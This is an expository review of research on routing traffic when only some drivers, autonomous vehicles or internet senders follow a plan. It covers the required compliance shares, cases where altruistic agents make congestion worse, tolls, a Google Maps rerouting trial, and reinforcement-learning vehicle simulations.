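Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Traffic Optimization for a Mixture of Self-Interested and Compliant Agents*, calculated the smallest share of compliant vehicles that a planner needs to reach the system optimum exactly. A selfish vehicle fits into the optimum only if its route is the fastest available, because it would otherwise switch, and has the lowest marginal cost, because the optimum would otherwise put no traffic on that route.

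On the two roads, the short road meets both conditions at the optimum and carries 60 vehicles, so 60 can be selfish. On the Braess network with 150 vehicles, the unused shortcut is faster than the planned routes but has a higher marginal cost, so no route meets both conditions and every vehicle has to comply. In the preprint of the same paper, Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2017) give an example in which ignoring the marginal-cost condition would overstate the tolerable amount of selfish traffic by about 60 per cent.

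For larger networks, they find the answer with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear. The program decides how much selfish traffic to allow between each origin and destination and which links it uses, and makes the total as large as possible. Four constraints apply:

- The selfish traffic for a trip cannot exceed all the traffic for that trip.
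- Vehicles that enter a junction must leave it, unless their trip ends there.
- No link may carry more selfish traffic than is compatible with the optimum.
- Selfish traffic may use only links on routes that meet both conditions.

A second linear program assigns the compliant vehicles to the remaining space. So although the general problem is NP-hard, it is easy to solve when enough agents comply to reach the optimum.

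Sharon and colleagues applied the method to six standard models of real road networks, with travel times that rise with the fourth power of traffic. The last column shows how much lower total travel time is at the optimum than when everyone is selfish.

| Road network | Nodes | Share that must comply | Saving in travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 74 | 19.7% | 3.0% |
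| Anaheim | 416 | 19.8% | 1.8% |
| Chicago Sketch | 933 | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 13,389 | 49.6% | 3.4% |
| Chicago Regional | 12,982 | 53.3% | 5.1% |

Larger networks need more compliance. Sharon and colleagues suggest this is because the optimum uses more routes as a network grows, while the number of routes that suit selfish drivers grows more slowly.

The linear program chooses which trips may be selfish, so the 13 per cent that must comply in Sioux Falls are specific trips, and a random group of that size would probably not achieve the optimum. The percentages are also the shares needed to reach the exact optimum. On the two roads, the last five of the 40 compliant vehicles bring only a quarter of the saving, so a planner who can accept a total slightly above the optimum may need far fewer compliant vehicles than the table lists.

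Choosing the volunteers well helps too. Hanna, Sharon and colleagues (2019), in *Selecting Compliant Agents for Opt-in Micro-Tolling*, picked agents by how much difference each one's compliance would make. In three traffic scenarios, recruiting 7.6 per cent of the agents this way raised social welfare by up to 10.9 per cent. This measures welfare instead of travel time, but it suggests that a small, well-chosen group can matter.

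### The compliant agents get the slow routes

LLF reaches the optimum by assigning the slowest routes to the agents that follow the plan. If 40 of the 100 vehicles on the two roads follow it, those 40 need 30 minutes every day and the 60 selfish ones need 25, whereas all of them would need 27.5 without a plan. The plan therefore benefits only the drivers who ignore it and leaves those who follow it worse off.

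Taking turns on the long road helps less than it did when everyone complied, because the selfish drivers never take a turn. If c vehicles comply, with c at least 40, and they share the 40 places on the long road equally, their average trip is 25 + 200/c minutes. Forty compliant vehicles are enough to minimize total travel time, but compliant drivers average less than the 27.5 minutes they would need without a plan only if there are more than 80 of them. Even with 90, they average 27.2 minutes, while the ten selfish drivers need 25.

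If ten of the 40 give in to the temptation to leave, traffic returns to the user equilibrium, and the remaining 30 neither sacrifice nor achieve anything.

Commercial fleets of self-driving cars would face the same difficulty. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) gives an example with two routes, which take 2 and 2.5 units of time at the optimum. A fleet operator could even out the difference by offering every customer the average time of 2.25. But customers could still drive their own cars along the faster route, so the offer is attractive only to people who find time in the fleet's car at most 8/9 as burdensome as time spent driving. According to the paper, an operator usually cannot expect all its customers to meet this condition.

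A more cautious planner could recommend only routes that nobody has a reason to leave. Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks*, design a navigation system on this principle that also allows for drivers who do not use it. Recommending only such routes usually means giving up the system optimum. On the two roads, such a system would recommend the 70/30 split that drivers reach by themselves.

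### Paying for compliance

Payments can make the two roads equally attractive. If each driver at the optimum pays a toll equivalent to the delay they cause others, 15 minutes on the short road and 10 on the long one, travel time plus toll is the same on both roads and nobody wants to switch. Only the five-minute difference between the tolls matters, so the planner could instead charge each of the 60 drivers on the short road the equivalent of two minutes and pay each of the 40 on the long road the equivalent of three. The payments balance, and every driver's total is equivalent to 27 minutes, half a minute less than without a plan.

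But this requires charging selfish drivers. If the planner can only pay those who comply, each of the 40 needs a payment worth at least 4.75 minutes to stay on the long road. That comes to at least 190 minutes in total, while the plan saves 50 minutes. The payments are a transfer rather than a waste, but somebody has to fund them, and the drivers who gain most from the plan contribute nothing.

Compulsory road pricing is unpopular, so Sharon and colleagues suggest paying drivers once to join a voluntary tolling scheme and then charging them for each trip according to their route. A navigation system in the car weighs tolls against travel time and suggests the best route. Drivers in the scheme are compliant in the sense that the planner can steer them with prices. The joining payment has to outweigh the tolls and slower trips they expect afterwards, so it matters how few drivers the planner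 needs.

A planner can also offer incentives after agents deviate from the plan. In *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025), a planner assigns new routes mid-trip to drivers who have left their original ones, and uses incentives to persuade them to comply.

Swamy shows that tolls and Stackelberg routing work better together than separately. Tolls alone can always produce the optimum, but on some networks they have to be enormous compared with the cost of a trip. The Stackelberg strategy LLF, used without tolls, cannot always bring the total cost below 1/α times the optimum, where α is the compliant share of traffic. Having compliant agents follow LLF while selfish agents pay tolls produces the optimum, and no selfish agent pays more than 1/α times the cost of an average trip at the optimum, which is at most twice that cost when half the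 traffic is compliant.

Tolls can also work when a few large users each control a substantial part of the traffic, as some companies do on the internet. Swamy proves that some set of tolls always makes the optimum an equilibrium for such users, even if they value time differently, as long as each can split its traffic among several routes. If every user must send all its traffic along one route, suitable tolls may not exist.

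## Can partial cooperation be worse than none?

Partial cooperation can be worse than none on some networks. When some agents consider the delay they cause others and the rest are selfish, the total delay can be higher than if everyone were selfish. This can happen even though each altruistic agent is trying to reduce that total and nobody has given it a bad plan.

### How an altruistic agent chooses

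An altruistic agent compares routes by marginal cost instead of travel time. If t(n) is the travel time on a road with n vehicles, and the slope t′(n) is the time that one more vehicle adds, the agent gives the road a cost of

t(n) + n × t′(n).

The second term is the delay to everyone else on the road. For a route with several roads, the agent adds up the totals for each road. Engineers could program this rule into self-driving cars. For cars that learn from experience, they could instead use a training reward that counts other people's delay.

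The rule works well on the two roads, even though nobody assigns routes. It gives the same totals as a planner who fills the slowest routes first, and it reaches the system optimum once 40 drivers are altruistic.

### A sacrifice that helps nobody

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows that adding one more road is enough for altruism to backfire. Its example has three parallel roads, one of which is closed to the altruistic agents. Suppose 50 cars and 50 trucks have to cross a river. A tunnel always takes 30 minutes, but trucks may not use it. A bridge takes 0.6 minutes per vehicle on it, and a ring road always takes 59 minutes.

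If everyone is selfish, the trucks take the bridge and the cars take the tunnel. Every trip takes 30 minutes, and the total is 3,000 minutes, within a minute of the system optimum.

Suppose the truck drivers become altruistic. A truck that moves from the bridge to the ring road loses 29 minutes but saves the other 49 trucks 0.6 minutes each, or 29.4 minutes in all, so the altruistic rule favors the move. But the bridge now takes 29.4 minutes, so a car switches to it from the tunnel and brings the bridge time back to 30. The truck driver has given up 29 minutes and nobody has gained anything. The next truck driver faces the same choice, and this continues until all the trucks are on the ring road.

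| | Ring road | Bridge | Tunnel | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers selfish | empty | 50 trucks, 30 minutes | 50 cars, 30 minutes | 3,000 |
| Truck drivers altruistic | 50 trucks, 59 minutes | 50 cars, 30 minutes | empty | 4,450 |

The altruistic drivers go wrong because they treat everyone else's route as fixed. If the car drivers became altruistic too, they would stay in the tunnel, and the total would return to about 3,000.

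### How much harm altruism can do

Brown's theorem covers networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, known as series-parallel networks. It compares the total cost in a mixed population with the total if the same agents were all selfish. If travel times are polynomials of degree p, such as p = 1 for linear costs, the ratio is at most

1 + p × (the altruistic share or the selfish share, whichever is smaller).

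| Altruistic share | Highest ratio, linear costs | Highest ratio, fourth-power costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The three-road network reaches these limits when the ring road takes just long enough to make altruistic drivers indifferent, which is 60 minutes in the example. The harm is greatest at an even split because it occurs only when altruistic agents give up their places and selfish agents take them.

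The harm is greater when travel time rises more steeply with traffic, because altruistic agents then accept longer detours. If the bridge's travel time rose with the fourth power of traffic and were still 30 minutes with 50 vehicles, one more vehicle would add about 150 minutes to the combined travel time of all drivers. A truck driver would therefore accept a ring road that took up to two and a half hours.

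Brown's proof also shows that, on series-parallel networks, the selfish agents' combined travel time is never higher than it would be if everyone were selfish, so any increase in total travel time falls on the altruistic agents.

In the worst case, a half-altruistic population does worse than a selfish one. Its limits are 1.5 for linear costs and 3 for the fourth power, while the price of anarchy is 1.33 and 2.15 respectively. Bonifaci and colleagues had shown that the total can be arbitrarily far above the optimum when a fixed share of agents is selfish, which left open whether altruism among the rest improves the worst case. Brown proves that for any mixture of the two groups, some costs are steep enough that altruism makes the worst case worse.

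### When altruism is guaranteed to help

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that turning selfish agents into altruistic ones never raises the total in a series-parallel network if every agent may use every route and no combination of connected roads is barred to everyone. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, which also covers series-parallel networks but doesn't assume both conditions.

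The river crossing does not meet the first condition. If the tunnel were open to trucks, altruistic truck drivers would use it instead of the ring road. The total would stay at 3,000 until more than half of all drivers were altruistic, then fall to 2,625 when three quarters were. Restrictions like the truck ban are common, and AI agents with different permissions would be in a similar position.

The second condition excludes networks that contain a hidden Braess's paradox. Suppose a trip has two stages, each with a choice between a narrow road and a wide one. If drivers are not allowed to take the wide road twice, the three remaining combinations are the routes of a Braess network, and the one using both narrow roads acts as the shortcut.

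Altruism can do harm on a Braess network even if every route is open to everyone. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) gives an example, described here with 100 vehicles. Each vehicle on a narrow road adds 0.6 minutes to that road's travel time. A wide road always takes 30 minutes, a bypass always takes 89 minutes, and the shortcut between the narrow roads takes no time. If everyone is selfish, half the drivers take each of the two normal routes, every trip takes 60 minutes, and the total travel time is 6,000 minutes.

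If half the drivers become altruistic, they take the 89-minute bypass, because each additional driver on a normal route would add 90 minutes to the total travel time. The selfish drivers then take the shortcut, which leads them over both narrow roads, so 50 vehicles congest those roads as much as 100 did before. The selfish drivers still need 60 minutes each, and the total travel time for all drivers is 7,450 minutes.

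A different rule for the altruistic agents would probably not solve the problem. An altruistic driver behaves like someone who pays a marginal-cost toll, which equals the delay they cause other drivers. Brown and Marden consider tolls that depend only on a road's own travel times and traffic. They prove that if drivers differ in how much they care about tolls and some hardly care at all, any such scheme that improves the worst case across all networks makes traffic worse on at least one network. Avoiding this requires either knowledge of the whole network or a simple network. For example, variants of the marginal-cost toll never make traffic worse on parallel roads open to every driver.

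These results treat each agent as a negligible part of the traffic. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies games with a finite number of players and finds that the worst case for linear congestion games gets worse as the players become more altruistic. The worst case improves with altruism when every player picks a single resource from the same list, as a few large AI agents choosing between servers might.

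### Predicting the effect on a particular network

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, by Yi and Wei (2026), gives conditions that a city or fleet operator can check for its own road network, whereas worst cases don't show what to expect on a particular network. In the paper's model, human drivers are selfish, autonomous vehicles are altruistic, and both can use every route. The travel time on each road is a constant plus a term that grows with a power of the traffic, and the power is the same on all roads.

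The total cannot rise if no route carries more human drivers than it did before any autonomous vehicles arrived, because the autonomous vehicles then only take places that human drivers used to fill. This condition fails on the Braess network because selfish drivers move onto a shortcut that nobody used before. The condition always holds when the network is a chain of stages, each a set of parallel roads.

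If every route takes equally long when empty, altruistic vehicles have no effect. Each route's marginal cost is then the same empty-road time plus a fixed multiple of its congestion delay, so altruistic and selfish vehicles rank the routes identically. The two roads in the earlier example take 10 and 20 minutes when empty, so they do not meet this condition.

The condition for harm applies when costs are linear and the altruistic share is small. It covers cases in which all the altruistic vehicles take the route with the lowest marginal cost and no human driver uses that route. Each altruistic vehicle loses time, and the human drivers gain time after adjusting their own routes. Total travel time rises if the altruistic vehicles together lose more than the human drivers gain.

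Yi and Wei illustrate both outcomes on a Braess network with an extra direct road from start to finish. With their first set of travel times, the total travel time falls or stays level as the share of altruistic vehicles grows, and is about 6 per cent lower when all vehicles are altruistic than when none are.

Yi and Wei then make the direct road slower, so that it takes 18.3 units of time when empty, while a selfish trip takes 13.89. An altruistic vehicle that switches to it loses 4.41 units. The switch would save the human drivers a combined 4.89 units or more if they kept to their routes, but after they adjust, it saves only 4.38, which is less than the altruistic vehicle loses. Total travel time therefore rises until about 5 per cent of vehicles are altruistic. The increase is only about 0.1 per cent, and Yi and Wei had to choose the travel times to produce it, so the example shows that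 harm is possible but not that it is likely or large on real roads.

Central control of the fleet would not help in this model. Yi and Wei prove that if travel times are convex, meaning that each additional vehicle adds at least as much time as the one before, a controller who routes all the autonomous vehicles to minimize total travel time reaches the same equilibrium as altruistic vehicles that choose for themselves. For a given pattern of human traffic, the controller's best assignment is one in which no autonomous vehicle could switch to a route where it would add less to total travel time, and altruistic vehicles settle into the same pattern on their own. Both take the human traffic as given. A planner who first works out how human drivers will respond, as in Stackelberg routing, can do better.

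### Networks with several owners

Cooperation can also be partial because each planner controls only part of the network. On the internet, providers manage traffic inside their own networks, while users or their software choose routes across several of them. *Partially Optimal Routing* (Acemoglu, Johari and Ozdaglar, 2007) studies what happens when each provider minimizes total delay within its own network and users selfishly choose routes across these networks.

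In one example, a provider owns two parallel connections that form the middle link of a Braess network. If users choose between them selfishly, crossing the link takes 0.31 units of time and the whole trip takes 4.19. If the provider divides the traffic optimally, the crossing time falls to 0.25. The faster crossing attracts more users, who add to the congestion on the links before and after it, and everyone's trip lengthens to 4.25.

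Acemoglu and colleagues prove that optimizing one part of a network can make the whole network worse only where Braess's paradox can occur, so it never happens on series-parallel networks. If each part has a single entry and exit and delays are linear, the total delay is at most 4/3 of the optimum, the same limit as when all drivers choose routes selfishly.

There is no such limit when a provider's network has several exits. In another of their examples, the provider can send traffic with almost no delay to an exit that leads away from congestion, or with no delay to one that leads onto a congested link outside its network. It chooses the second to avoid a negligible delay on its own network, and the total delay can become arbitrarily many times the optimum. A provider may also prefer not to manage its traffic at all, because a slower network attracts fewer users.

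### Outside traffic

In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) look for the same effect in games where each agent either cooperates or defects. In one example, the average payoff is 20 if everyone defects and 21 if everyone cooperates, but only about 16 if just under half cooperate. Selfish agents always defect. Altruistic agents choose whatever raises the average, but when the average is at its lowest, neither choice raises it. A population with enough altruists can therefore get stuck there, with an average payoff 20 per cent lower than if everyone were selfish.

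Such a population would not stay stuck for long, because after a small change in either direction the altruists would move away from the low point. Hill and colleagues also prove that altruism can do harm in these games only if the graph of total welfare against the share of cooperators is U-shaped or otherwise convex. The graph for two parallel roads with linear costs has the opposite shape, so altruistic drivers cannot get stuck in this way.

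### A little cooperation from everyone

A planner could ask every agent for a small concession instead of relying on a few very cooperative ones. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) analyse drivers who accept any route at most slightly slower than the fastest.

Suppose a trip has ten stages, and each stage offers the earlier choice between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers need ten hours. If each driver instead takes the fixed-time road in one stage, with a tenth of them doing so at each stage, everyone needs 9.1 hours. A driver who broke the arrangement would need nine hours. By accepting a trip about 1 per cent longer than the fastest available, everyone saves 9 per cent of the time that selfish driving takes.

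The same tolerance can also make traffic worse if drivers take badly chosen routes. When drivers accept trips up to 1 per cent longer and travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, Cheng and Jiang's bounds allow total travel time to rise by roughly 10 per cent on general networks. If all drivers share one origin and destination on a series-parallel network, it can rise by at most 1 per cent.

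### Is more compliance always better?

Partial cooperation is never worse than none if a planner correctly predicts how the selfish agents will respond and chooses the best plan. The planner can always match the total cost of the all-selfish case by sending compliant agents along the routes they would have chosen selfishly. It has no reason to change those routes unless doing so lowers the total cost. When more agents join the plan, the planner can leave them on their current routes, so the total cost need not rise. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) finds this pattern in a model of a busy highway section where vehicles enter and leave. As the share of centrally controlled vehicles grows, the total cost stays flat over wide ranges and falls only at certain thresholds.

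Agents that each follow the marginal-cost rule do not provide this protection, because they do not anticipate how the selfish agents will respond. Adding more of them is safe on networks that meet Hill and Brown's conditions. On other networks, an operator would need to calculate the new equilibrium before assuming that a more altruistic fleet will reduce congestion.

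## What happened when only part of the traffic was coordinated?

Coordinating a small part of ordinary road traffic can make traffic slightly faster overall. The best evidence is a trial Google ran through its navigation app in ten large US cities. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, call it the first large real-world study of how navigation platforms can improve traffic.

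### Google's trial in ten cities

For six months, Google Maps alternated from day to day between its normal routing and a modified version. In each city, the researchers had chosen about 100 road segments that were regularly congested. On days with the modified version, the app ranked routes through those segments lower than usual and directed drivers around them if another route took about as long and used similar kinds of road. This changed the recommended route for under 2 per cent of the observed trips.

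The researchers switched whole cities rather than randomly chosen trips because all drivers share the same roads. If half the trips on a given day had avoided a bottleneck, the other half would also have benefited from the lighter traffic, and comparing the halves would have missed much of the benefit.

Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2 per cent. Across all the segments that the trial affected, they rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent in the morning and afternoon peaks. These smaller figures are a better measure of the trial's overall effect, because they include the roads that received the diverted traffic. Travel times fell by 0.7 per cent, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds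 rose by about 4.6 per cent.

Gains of this size are plausible for so few trips. Suppose the two roads in the earlier example are at the user equilibrium, with 70 vehicles on the short road and 30 on the long one, and an app moves two vehicles to the long road. If nobody else reacts, the total falls from 2,750 minutes to 2,732, or by 0.65 per cent, and the two drivers who moved lose only half a minute each. It is a coincidence that this is close to the measured 0.7 per cent, but the example shows that a few well-chosen trips matter because they leave a road where each vehicle delays many others.

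A permanent version of the modified app might bring a smaller benefit than the trial did, because other drivers would have time to learn which roads had become emptier and switch to them. In the example, the short road is a minute faster than the long one after the move. If two other drivers notice and take it, the total returns to 2,750 and the gain is lost. Drivers had little chance to do this in the trial. The app steered its own users away from the bottlenecks, and everyone else found those roads emptier one day and back to normal the next.

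Faster roads can also attract trips that people would not otherwise have made. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that this is why the researchers "only operated at the margin."

The trial coordinated a small share of drivers while most chose their own routes. It did not measure how much damage some drivers would do by leaving a plan that the whole city had been following. It also provides little evidence about drivers' willingness to comply, because the alternatives took about as long as the original routes and Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers it rerouted.

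### When more drivers follow an app

A navigation app normally tries to find a good route for each driver separately. Earlier Google research, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), measured the benefit to those drivers in a simulation of Salt Lake City. Users saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time on average, and 12.5 per cent if the app changed their route. A saving for users is not necessarily a saving for everybody, and the simulation used the light traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic.

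Cornacchia and colleagues addressed the question more directly by simulating traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with different shares of drivers following an app. They raised the share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points, with ten random draws of users at each step. As described earlier, the effect of high adoption on carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic differed by city, while the result in light traffic was simpler.

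| City | Light traffic, everyone follows the app | Heavy traffic, adoption with the lowest emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | Emissions 2 to 5% lower | 70 to 80% |
| Milan | 7 to 11% lower | 60 or 70% for two services, 100% for Google Maps and TomTom |
| Rome | Between 4% lower and 2% higher | 20 to 70%, depending on the service |

On quiet roads, emissions in Florence and Milan fell almost in proportion to the number of users. Finding the fastest route for each driver separately works well when drivers hardly delay one another, but it works less well as traffic grows because it keeps sending people to the same roads.

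Cornacchia and colleagues tracked this crowding by counting the road segments that at least one vehicle used. The count rose slightly until between 25 and 50 per cent of drivers followed the app, then fell. At full adoption, it was 12 to 14 per cent lower than without the app in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent lower in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent lower in Rome. The app's fuel-saving setting produced much the same pattern. Each route was sensible for one car, but the routes overlapped.

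On an artificial grid of streets where all the vehicles made the same trip, emissions kept falling as more vehicles followed the app, even though they used fewer streets. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first in the middle of the grid, emissions stopped falling once a large share of vehicles followed the app. This was because of the junctions where the two streams met, not the use of fewer streets in itself.

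In heavy traffic in Rome, it helps when some drivers ignore an app that everyone else follows, because full adoption is worse than partial adoption for every service in the simulation. In Milan, emissions rise when some drivers ignore Google Maps.

The app's apparent benefit also depends on how well the other drivers choose their routes. In the main simulations, drivers without the app misjudged the travel time of each road segment by a random factor between one and five, and part of the app's benefit comes from correcting this large error. The results were similar when the researchers set the upper limit at three or seven, but a driver whose estimates can be off by a factor of three is still badly informed.

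*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) reports a different simulation, in which traffic improves when 30 to 60 per cent of drivers follow routes that adapt to conditions. The simulation models congestion as an infection that spreads from road to road. Congestion spreads least, relative to how fast it clears, when 40 per cent of drivers use such routes. The range in Cornacchia and colleagues' three cities is wider, so 40 per cent is probably not the best share everywhere.

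### Self-driving cars that look after themselves

Self-driving cars could learn their routes by trial and error instead of following an app. Researchers simulate this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to choose those that earn a higher reward. A car rewarded for keeping its own trip short is a selfish agent in the sense used here, but it has to discover the fastest route.

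*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) tested self-driving cars on a model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles. Simulated human drivers first spent 300 days learning which of four routes suited them. Self-driving cars then replaced 40 per cent of these drivers and trained for 10,000 simulated days, and the researchers measured the results over another 100 days.

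The selfish cars, a minority of the traffic, cut their own travel times by 3.7 per cent and raised those of the human drivers by 1.7 per cent. Average travel time for all vehicles fell by 0.5 per cent, probably because the human drivers were not at an optimum to begin with, or even at an exact user equilibrium. They chose routes partly at random, which left some good ones underused, and the selfish cars took them.

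Psarou and colleagues then added a social term to the reward. For each car, they reran the day's traffic without it and added up the time everyone else would have saved. This total is the delay the car caused others, which is part of its marginal cost. They subtracted a tenth of that delay from the car's reward.

| Change in travel time, Ingolstadt | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | All vehicles |
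|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish reward | −3.7% | +1.7% | −0.5% |
| Reward with a small social term | −3.8% | +1.1% | −0.9% |

The human drivers still lost time, but about a third less. The cars' improvement is too small to mean much, since results varied by about 0.7 percentage points between runs. The change for human drivers is much larger than the variation in their results.

Doubling the weight on delay to others helped the human drivers by only another 0.1 points and left the cars 1.3 points worse off, so the total was no better than with selfish cars. Still larger weights made the total worse. In theory, a car that gives other people's time the same weight as its own should do most for the total, at least while the human drivers keep to their habits, as they did in this simulation. The cars probably had trouble learning, because the delay that one car causes is spread over many other trips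 and changes whenever the other cars try something new. That makes it a much noisier signal than the car's own travel time. The altruism paradox of the previous section cannot explain the result, because it requires selfish drivers who change their behavior in response.

The social term also takes a lot of computation. Training 414 cars for 10,000 days required more than four million extra simulations, so the researchers tried giving the term only to the cars whose choices affected traffic most. Giving it to 40 per cent of the cars kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. When only 10 per cent had it, those cars were slightly slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the selfish cars around them were 4.2 per cent faster. As with the planner who fills the slowest routes first, the agents that cooperate end up worse off.

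### What the fleet is told to want

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compares six goals that a fleet's owner could set for its cars, using the road network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. In the simulation, learning cars replaced 377 of 1,200 human drivers. The cars trained for 3,000 simulated days while the human drivers kept to what they had already learned, and then both groups adapted to each other for another 2,000 days.

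| What each car tries to do | Travel time of cars | Travel time of human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and its group's | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's trips | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
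| Lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four goals led to almost the same traffic. As long as a car's own trip made up a good part of the reward, the cars took the most attractive routes and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The differences between these four rows are small and each row averages only three runs, so the differences don't reliably show which goal is best.

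In the fifth row, cars that tried to shorten everyone's trips lengthened the average trip by 7 per cent. Their own trips took nearly a quarter longer, and the human drivers gained almost nothing. This is probably another failure to learn. Each car's reward was the average travel time of everyone who set out within five minutes of it, and a single car hardly changes that average. The social term in Ingolstadt avoids part of this problem by isolating each car's effect.

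The average also hides differences between trips. Under every goal, human drivers were slower than before on some trips, while on others their times stayed the same or improved. The effect on a trip depended on how the routes crossed and who had priority at the junctions.

All these cars learned separately, even when they shared a goal. An operator that plans for the whole fleet behaves differently because it accounts for the delay its cars cause one another. *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) studied such a fleet with 1,000 drivers and two routes. The operator knew the travel times and could predict how many human drivers would take each route.

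A small fleet that minimized its own total travel time put all its cars on the better route. Its cars gained, the human drivers lost, and traffic as a whole became less efficient. A large fleet with the same goal made traffic more efficient, and the human drivers gained more than the fleet did. When one operator owned every car on the road, minimizing the fleet's total travel time meant minimizing everyone's, which is also a planner's goal. About 60 per cent of the cars then took the better route, which was the system optimum.

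The effect depends on both the share of selfish cars and whether they have the same owner. Four hundred selfish cars with one owner take account of delays that 400 with separate owners ignore. Jamróz and colleagues also found that a fleet was less able to exploit human drivers in heavy congestion, when both groups tend to make similar choices. Large fleets that tried to slow down human drivers made traffic swing back and forth, which slowed everyone, including the fleets.

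### Starting from the best plan

In all these simulations, the cars joined traffic that had room for improvement. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) includes a case that starts from the optimum. Twenty-two drivers choose between a short road, where they have to give way at a junction, and a longer road with priority. If everyone takes the short road, all trips are as fast as possible and nobody gains by switching. If everyone takes the long road, all trips are slower, but still nobody gains by switching alone, because a lone driver on the short road would have to wait for the others.

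When the researchers replaced one driver in the good equilibrium with a learning car, the car soon found the short road and traffic returned to normal. When they replaced ten drivers, most learning methods had not brought traffic back to the optimum after thousands of simulated days. The two that succeeded took far longer than any real commuter would tolerate. With some methods, problems began with only four learning cars. Traffic could also shift from the good equilibrium to the bad one if the human drivers changed their habits in response.

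The cars caused this damage by leaving the short road to experiment, and each one's experiments changed the travel times that the others were trying to learn from. Selfishness does not explain it, because a selfish driver who knew the travel times would have stayed on the short road. The theory of selfish routing assumes that agents know which route is fastest, so it misses the main risk here.

### Internet senders that do not slow down

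Computers that send data over the internet share links much as drivers share roads, but they choose their speed, not their route. No central planner sets these speeds. By custom, a sender speeds up gradually until some of its data gets lost, which it treats as a sign that a link is full, and then slows down sharply. This rule serves as a shared plan. If all the senders on a link follow it under similar conditions, they get roughly equal shares of the link's capacity.

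The rule became standard after the network failed without it. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Jacobson recalls that in October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Senders kept resending data that the overloaded network had not delivered, which overloaded it further.

Nothing forces a sender to follow the customary rule of slowing down when data is lost. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, a method that estimates a link's capacity and delay and, in its original version, largely ignores lost data. In *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) examined how BBR competes with connections that follow the rule. A single BBR connection took about 40 per cent of a link's capacity, even against 16 connections that followed it. Each of the 16 got about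 3.75 per cent, more than a third less than the roughly 5.9 per cent that an equal split among all 17 would have given it.

The link was full either way, so it carried about as much data as before. The one sender mostly took capacity from the others, so the change in total throughput is a poor measure of how much they lost. Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-Dominant Internet?*, calculate that the advantage of using BBR shrinks as more senders adopt it, and that senders could settle into a stable mix of the two methods, where none would gain by switching.

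A population of only greedy senders may do worse. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) analysed senders that adjust the customary rule to get as much capacity as they can. With the older version of the rule, in which heavy losses carried a severe penalty, the resulting equilibrium was reasonably efficient. With newer versions that recover from losses more easily, it was very inefficient, because overloading the link did senders less harm.

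### How good was the plan to begin with?

Comparing a shortest-path plan with an optimal one suggested that a minority that ignores the plan improves results when the plan is bad and worsens them when it is good. The cases mostly fit this pattern when sorted from the worst starting point to the best.

| Traffic at the start | What a minority did | Effect on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Rome follows an app in heavy traffic | Ignored the app | Lower emissions |
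| Ordinary traffic in ten US cities | Under 2% of trips avoided bottlenecks | Speeds up about 0.35% on affected roads |
| Simulated human drivers in Csömör and Ingolstadt | 31% and 40% became selfish learning cars | Travel time down 1.0% and 0.5%, but human drivers slower |
| Everyone in Milan follows Google Maps in heavy traffic | Ignored the app | Higher emissions |
| Internet senders share a link about equally | One sender did not slow down | About the same total, but the others lost over a third of their speed |
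| 22 drivers at the optimum | Ten became learning cars | Most learning methods failed to restore the optimum |

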